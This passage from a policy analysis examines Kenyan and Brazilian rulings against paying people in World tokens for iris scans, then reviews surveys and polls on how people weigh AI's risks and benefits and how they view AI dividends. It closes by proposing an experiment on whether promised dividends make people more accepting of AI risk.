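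Aburili found that the consent was not free, specific or informed. She wrote that the tokens "could be seen as an irresistible incentive", especially by vulnerable people who knew little about their privacy rights, and that people might feel they had to agree in order to get them. In her view, the company was "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". She also wrote that people might not understand the long-term risks of handing over an iris scan, and she found no evidence that the company had dealt with them adequately.

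The company also lost on grounds unrelated to money. The Act requires anyone who plans to process data in a way likely to endanger people's rights to assess the risks first. The company said it had submitted an assessment in June 2022, but the commissioner had raised concerns about it, and Aburili found that the company had not met the requirement. She also found that the company had started scanning before it registered with the commissioner, continued after being told to stop, and sent data abroad without showing that the data would be protected there.

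She prohibited the company and its partners from using the Orb to collect Kenyans' biometric data without an adequate assessment, or with consent obtained by offering the Worldcoin token. She also gave them seven days to destroy the data they had, under the commissioner's supervision. The Katiba Institute, the lead applicant, has since welcomed the data's deletion.

### Whether any payment would have been unlawful

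Aburili did not hold that paying for personal data is always unlawful. She did not adopt the groups' argument that nobody can waive a fundamental right, which would have ruled out any payment. She wrote that tokens could compromise consent if a company used them without adequate transparency, which suggests that a more transparent company might be allowed to pay. Her order also mentions only one cryptocurrency and one device.

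But parts of the judgment go further. The order bars World from offering its token for scans even after a proper risk assessment. And Aburili's point that people might feel they had to agree to get the reward applies to any payment for a scan, since only people who agree to the scan are paid.

On the most natural reading, the judge ruled against this particular payment for iris scans, which a company offered to poor people after telling them very little. The payment may not have decided the case, because if an agent accepted the terms for a man who didn't know what they were, the man did not consent, whether or not he got any tokens.

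### Brazil's ban

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, opened its investigation in November 2024, around the time World launched there. In January 2025 it ordered the company to stop paying people, in cryptocurrency or any other form, for a World ID created from an iris scan in Brazil. The order set no threshold, so even a very small payment would violate it. The company could still scan people without paying them.

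Brazilian law requires consent to be free, informed and unequivocal, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as biometrics. *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, a later vote by Arthur Sabbat (2025), one of the authority's directors, sets out the inspectors' reasoning. They thought that payment made a person's decision less autonomous and would influence vulnerable or poor people more. Sabbat added that World had concentrated its scanning sites in outlying districts and places busy with low-income people, and that media coverage had advertised the chance to earn money.

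The authority's notice, reprinted in Mercado&Consumo's *ANPD suspende coleta de íris em troca de criptomoedas por startup*, also describes the processing as particularly serious because the company could not delete the biometric data and people could not effectively withdraw their consent. People cannot change their irises as they would a stolen password. The deletion in Kenya suggests that World can destroy at least some of what it collects, but a High Court judge ordered that deletion, and few people could expect to get such an order.

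Tools for Humanity tried three times to get round the ban.

| Board's decision | What the company wanted | Why the board refused |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | To overturn the ban, or have 45 more days to comply | Payment interfered with free consent |
| March 2025 | To move the payment to a separate mini-app, and to rely on fraud prevention instead of consent as its legal basis | People would still receive money for a scan, and the reasons for relying on consent had not changed |
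| August 2025 | To stop paying people for their own scans but reward them for bringing in friends | The money would still depend on collecting irises |

ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 3/2025* (2025) records that all four directors who voted on the first appeal rejected it. The company then paused its Brazilian operations, according to BitNotícias. When it announced in March that it would resume, the board threatened it with a fine of R$50,000 a day. Iagê Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, pointed out that the company itself had called consent the legal basis that best protected the people it scanned. It wanted to stop relying on consent while the authority was asking whether the consent it had obtained was valid.

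Under the third proposal, people would receive nothing for their own scan, but after 24 hours they could invite friends and earn tokens if those friends had their irises scanned too. The authority's technical staff thought this complied with the ban because it removed the direct link between a person's scan and a payment. Sabbat disagreed, arguing that the company had changed only the form of the interference with consent.

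Sabbat was probably right. New users could earn tokens only after a scan, so they would still need a scan to get money. The scheme would also give people a financial reason to persuade their friends, who might trust them more than they would trust a company.

Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order* dates the last of these refusals to 6 August 2025. That refusal seems to be the latest published decision on the ban. It is unclear whether the authority has since finished its wider investigation or would allow any form of payment in future.

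### Did the money distort people's judgement?

In Nairobi in August 2023, one man waiting for a scan told the BBC he was there because he was jobless and broke. Another said he wasn't worried about his data as long as the money came.

In Brazil, A Gazeta do Amapá reported, the company complained of misinformation and said that World complied with the law. It later told the Brazilian authority that the tokens were an incentive to use its app and had no direct link to the scan. This is hard to accept because in a letter of May 2025, which Sabbat quotes, the company described the tokens as normally available to anyone in the world who verified a World ID.

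The two men in Nairobi clearly came for the money, but that does not show it clouded their judgement. The jobless man may have thought carefully about his privacy and decided that $50 was worth more to him. The man who wasn't worried about his data seems more likely to have ignored the risk. But he might have been just as unworried about a free scan, as many people are when they unlock a phone with their face.

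Miriam Wimmer, the director who led the first appeal, made the fullest case that payment undermined consent. She argued that money was often people's main or only reason for agreeing, and that they gave little or no thought to the risks or even to the purpose of the scan, which is a claim about distorted judgement. She also thought that they felt compelled to agree to meet immediate needs, which is a claim about an irresistible offer. Her evidence was that many people seemed not to know that World was using their data to create a global digital identity, from which she inferred that they had agreed only for the money.

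That is a reasonable inference about their motives, but it does not show that the money caused their ignorance, because the company had also explained itself badly. To separate the two causes, someone would have to offer the scan to some people with tokens and to others without, give everyone the same explanation, and then ask what they had agreed to. Neither the Kenyan court nor the Brazilian authority had such evidence. When Halpern's team ran a similar comparison with American patients, those offered more money understood the trials about as well as those offered less.

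Payment could also have contributed to the ignorance in a way that such an experiment would miss. A company that gives away $50 can attract a queue without explaining why anyone would want a World ID. If it had offered only the ID, it would have had to persuade people that the ID was useful, and they would probably have learned more about it. Ruth Grant worries that people who can buy agreement may stop explaining themselves, which fits this case better than the usual worry that money distorts a volunteer's judgment.

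Both rulings therefore presumed at least part of the harm. Aburili wrote mostly about what people "might" feel or "may" fail to understand, and the groups that brought the case had not been scanned. Miola stressed that the Brazilian findings were provisional and that the authority could still conclude the consent was valid.

Such a presumption has good legal reasons behind it. The Kenyan commissioner cited a European ruling that a company must prove it obtained valid consent, so a regulator does not have to prove that consent was invalid. Stopping payments during an investigation also makes sense if people cannot undo a scan, provided the investigation ends within a reasonable time. But a ruling that rests on the company's failure to prove its case is weak evidence about how money affects people's thinking.

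The size of the payment is also a poor explanation of what went wrong in Kenya. Volunteers in the Kenyan malaria study could earn about ten times as much, but an ethics committee had approved that study and the researchers checked that volunteers understood it. Emanuel would probably say that World's main fault was scanning people before anyone had properly assessed the risk. The assessment Kenyan law requires is weaker than an ethics review because the company does it itself, but it has a similar purpose.

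The Brazilian ban is open to the same objection as a cap on payments to research volunteers. A poor woman in São Paulo may still let World scan her iris, but she can no longer get anything for it. If the scan is too dangerous to pay for, one might ask why the authority allows it at all. The authority's best answer is that unpaid scans attract only people who want the ID for other reasons, and that a complete ban would have been drastic before the investigation had finished. The company paused instead of offering unpaid scans, which suggests that it expected few such people, although it had also said that it needed time to change its app.

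### How far the rulings reach

In both countries, people could avoid the risk to their data by refusing the scan, and the law required the company to get each person's consent to a particular use of that data. Refusing an AI dividend paid to everyone would not let a person avoid the risks of AI, and the law does not require each person's consent to those risks. A court therefore could not find that the dividend had invalidated anyone's consent.

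A free AI service is a closer match to paying people for iris scans. A regulator could ask whether the free year of ChatGPT in India affected people's agreement to let OpenAI train on their conversations. Undue inducement would be harder to establish there, because conversations are usually less sensitive than iris scans and users get the service itself instead of cash.

The rulings would matter most if people could claim a dividend only with a World ID or something like it. A court could then ask whether someone who needed the income had freely agreed to the scan. If the public were already owed the dividend, requiring a scan would be a threat to withhold it, and people would have a stronger complaint than the Kenyans who queued for free tokens.

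## Surveys on AI risk and AI benefits

The rulings on iris scans relied on presumptions about how money affects people's thinking. Surveys on AI at least show how closely people's views of its risks follow their views of its benefits, and what people think of the offers so far.

### Ratings of risk and benefit

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 119 academic AI experts and a roughly representative sample of 1,100 German adults. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, followed in April 2026. Each person read 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" or "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how risky each one would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

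| | German public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between perceived risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Weight of benefit in predicting the overall rating | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Weight of risk in predicting the overall rating | −0.36 | −0.20 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that perceived risk fell in a perfect linear relationship as perceived benefit rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation of −0.64 means that a German who finds AI useful will probably also find it fairly safe, though some may see both high benefit and high risk. The weights show how much the overall rating changes with either benefit or risk when the other stays the same. For the public, benefit has about twice the weight of risk.

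The German survey's figures are weaker evidence than they seem that spending money on AI's benefits would raise support more than spending it on safety. "Useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to many people, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.87, so usefulness was bound to predict approval well. The survey also measured everything at once, so the ratings may all reflect a general liking or dislike of AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which analyses the same survey, does recommend demonstrating AI's benefits, though it warns that high risk can undo their effect.

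The balance may also differ between countries. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), by the same team, compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. The German participants again gave benefit about twice the weight of risk, but the Chinese participants weighted them almost equally (0.48 and −0.46). Both were small convenience samples, so the difference may not hold for the two populations in general.

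None of the 71 statements mentioned a dividend. The closest was that AI "increases the wealth of many people". On a scale from −100 to +100, the German public rated this +4 for usefulness and −10 overall. They thought it about as unlikely as AI destroying humanity (−18 and −20). People this doubtful that AI will make many of them richer might not be swayed much by the promise of a dividend.

### Users and non-users

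Free chatbots are an AI benefit that many people already have, so their users might be less worried about AI's risks. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults conducted between 16 June and 19 July 2026. The table groups them by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| | Never | Up to a few times | Many times or almost daily |
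|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect a negative impact on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Expect a positive impact on education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, but just as likely to expect it to harm jobs and privacy. The two groups seem to differ mainly in how much good they expect AI to do. *LLMs for health* (2026) similarly found that people who had never used a chatbot saw fewer benefits in using one for health questions, but linked perceived risk to education, political orientation and how much people like to question their doctors.

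Most heavy users also wanted more regulation, and their share was only eight percentage points lower than that of non-users. If free AI services make people more willing to accept AI's risks, the effect so far has been small.

Even those eight points may not result from using AI, because worried people may avoid it. Suppose 100 people are worried about AI and 100 are not, and 30 of the worried and 70 of the unworried sign up for a free chatbot. Then 30% of users are worried, compared with 70% of non-users, even if the chatbot changes nobody's mind. Worry probably does keep some people from using AI. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), concern about AI's effects on mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs was the best predictor of frequent personal use among middle-aged people, ahead of digital skills and education.

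Differences between age groups also count against the idea that using AI makes people comfortable with it. In the Annenberg survey, about 85% of adults under 30 had used AI in the past month, compared with 66% of those aged 65 or over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30% of the older one.

A better test would follow the same people over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both spring and summer, so it could check whether those who started using AI in between became less worried, but its report does not include that comparison. Becoming less worried would not necessarily be a mistake. Someone who tries a chatbot learns how often it gets things wrong, but very little about whether a much more powerful system could escape human control. The survey also did not separate people who use AI for free from those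 who pay.

### Opinion on AI funds and dividends

Most Americans seem to like the idea of a public stake in AI companies. On 18 and 19 June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about a proposal to make the companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Support was 69% among a random half (849 people) who were told that "a Senator" had proposed this, and 64% among the other 841, who were told that the senator was Bernie Sanders. Naming Sanders lowered Republican support from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

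The 69% probably overstates how many people had a firm opinion. Sanders introduced his bill on the first day of the poll, and the question had no neutral or unsure option. When the same survey asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% answered that they did not know enough to say. The question about the fund also did not mention a dividend or voting power, so supporters might have wanted money, control over the companies, or just to see the companies lose half their stock.

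A dividend looks popular but less dominant when people can also choose other policies. In early June, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked about 1,000 adults to tick every AI policy they wanted from state or federal policymakers. A tax combined with a dividend came first, but only 39.9% ticked it.

For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public could help govern AI, asked more detailed questions of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Two-thirds were under 35 and all had joined through an online panel, so they do not represent the world's population. Asked what they would most want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. But 67% wanted a global AI fund to deliver its money as cash sent directly to people. The project suspects that people want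 public services but do not trust governments to provide them, since 56% distrusted their own government.

These answers suggest that a dividend would be a poor way to ease worries about work. When asked to choose, 52% preferred a society with guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one with a guaranteed income. Those who preferred jobs often said that work gave them purpose and company.

Of those surveyed, 46% thought AI wealth should be shared because AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% saw sharing it as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for personal data. People who think the money was partly theirs to begin with have less reason to feel grateful for it.

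### Wanting the money and wanting AI slowed

Americans were also worried about AI in the months when companies and politicians were making these offers. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The poll came out ten days before Anthropic announced its fund and Musk promised his first SpaceX share, so neither offer could have affected the answers.

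Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of 1,001 people already preferred slowing AI down, while 8% preferred speeding it up. The survey was for a think tank that favours caution. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reported that 77% of Americans in a 2025 poll said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress. The alternative was rushing and risking mistakes, which few people would choose. The polls are worded too differently to show a trend.

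No poll seems to have asked the same people about both an AI dividend and the pace of AI. Verasight came closest, because it asked everyone in its June survey whether the federal government should have the authority to block an AI system that posed a risk, and 81% said yes. It has not published how these answers overlap with support for the fund. But if 81% of the people who saw the unnamed version wanted the government to have this authority and 69% wanted the fund, at least 50% wanted both, because the two figures add up to 150%. That would be at least 72% of the fund's supporters.

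This is good evidence against the idea that people who want a share of AI's profits have stopped caring about its risks. It does not show whether supporting the fund makes people care less, because support for the power to block among the fund's opponents could have been anywhere from 39% to 100%. The fund's supporters had also not received money from it.

### The missing experiment

A survey experiment could test whether promised benefits make people more accepting of AI risk by telling a random group of respondents about an AI dividend and comparing their support for AI development or regulation with everyone else's. No published experiment seems to have done this, although some have come close. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical AI regulations that varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology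 firms wrote them, and whether they were national or international. Adding a yearly payment to some of the proposals would have tested how much safety people would trade for money.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working for a company whose AI had feelings, varied what they read about safeguards, and measured their support for the project. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes experiments in the US and UK in which telling people that AI replaces jobs lowered their trust in democratic institutions. Since a short message about AI's economic effects can change political attitudes, a message about a dividend might too.

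A suitable experiment would give all participants the same short account of AI's risks, tell them that AI companies expect very large profits, and then randomly assign them to four groups.

| Group | What people read next |
|---|---|
| Profits only | nothing more |
| Fixed dividend | a new law will pay every adult $1,000 a year, whatever happens to AI companies |
| Linked dividend | a new law will pay every adult about $1,000 a year, rising and falling with AI companies' profits |
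| Company gift | AI companies have volunteered to pay every adult $1,000 a year, whatever happens to their profits |

Everyone would then estimate the chance that an AI accident will kill more than 1,000 people in the next ten years. They would say whether AI should develop faster, more slowly or at its present pace, and whether they support a law that lets the government block dangerous models even if this reduces AI profits. Finally, they could send a message about that law to their representative in Congress, which takes a little more effort than ticking a box.

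| If this is right | Estimated chance of an accident | Support for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits distort judgement of risk | lower in the dividend groups than with profits only | lower in the same groups |
| Benefits change people's interests | the same in every group | lower with the linked dividend only |
| People see a company's money as a bribe | the same, or higher with the company gift | higher with the company gift |
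| Generous benefits do no harm | the same in every group | the same in every group |

The fixed dividend is the most useful comparison, because its recipients would keep all the money if the law passed. If they supported the law less than people who had read only about profits, self-interest could not easily explain the difference. Defenders of AI dividends might expect more people in the dividend groups to be content with AI's present pace, since they would share the gains. This contentment would not indicate corrupted judgement if the groups' risk estimates and support for the law held steady.

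The researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each group, or 4,400 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a fall in support from 80% to 75%. The German power-line study surveyed more people than that.

A survey like this would still test only how people respond to a promised benefit, but the SpaceX gift may allow a partial test with real assets. Researchers could compare parents whose children are just young enough to qualify with parents whose children are just too old, because the two groups should otherwise be very similar. However, the oldest children who qualify will also be among the first who can sell, so researchers would learn little about families who hold the shares for years.
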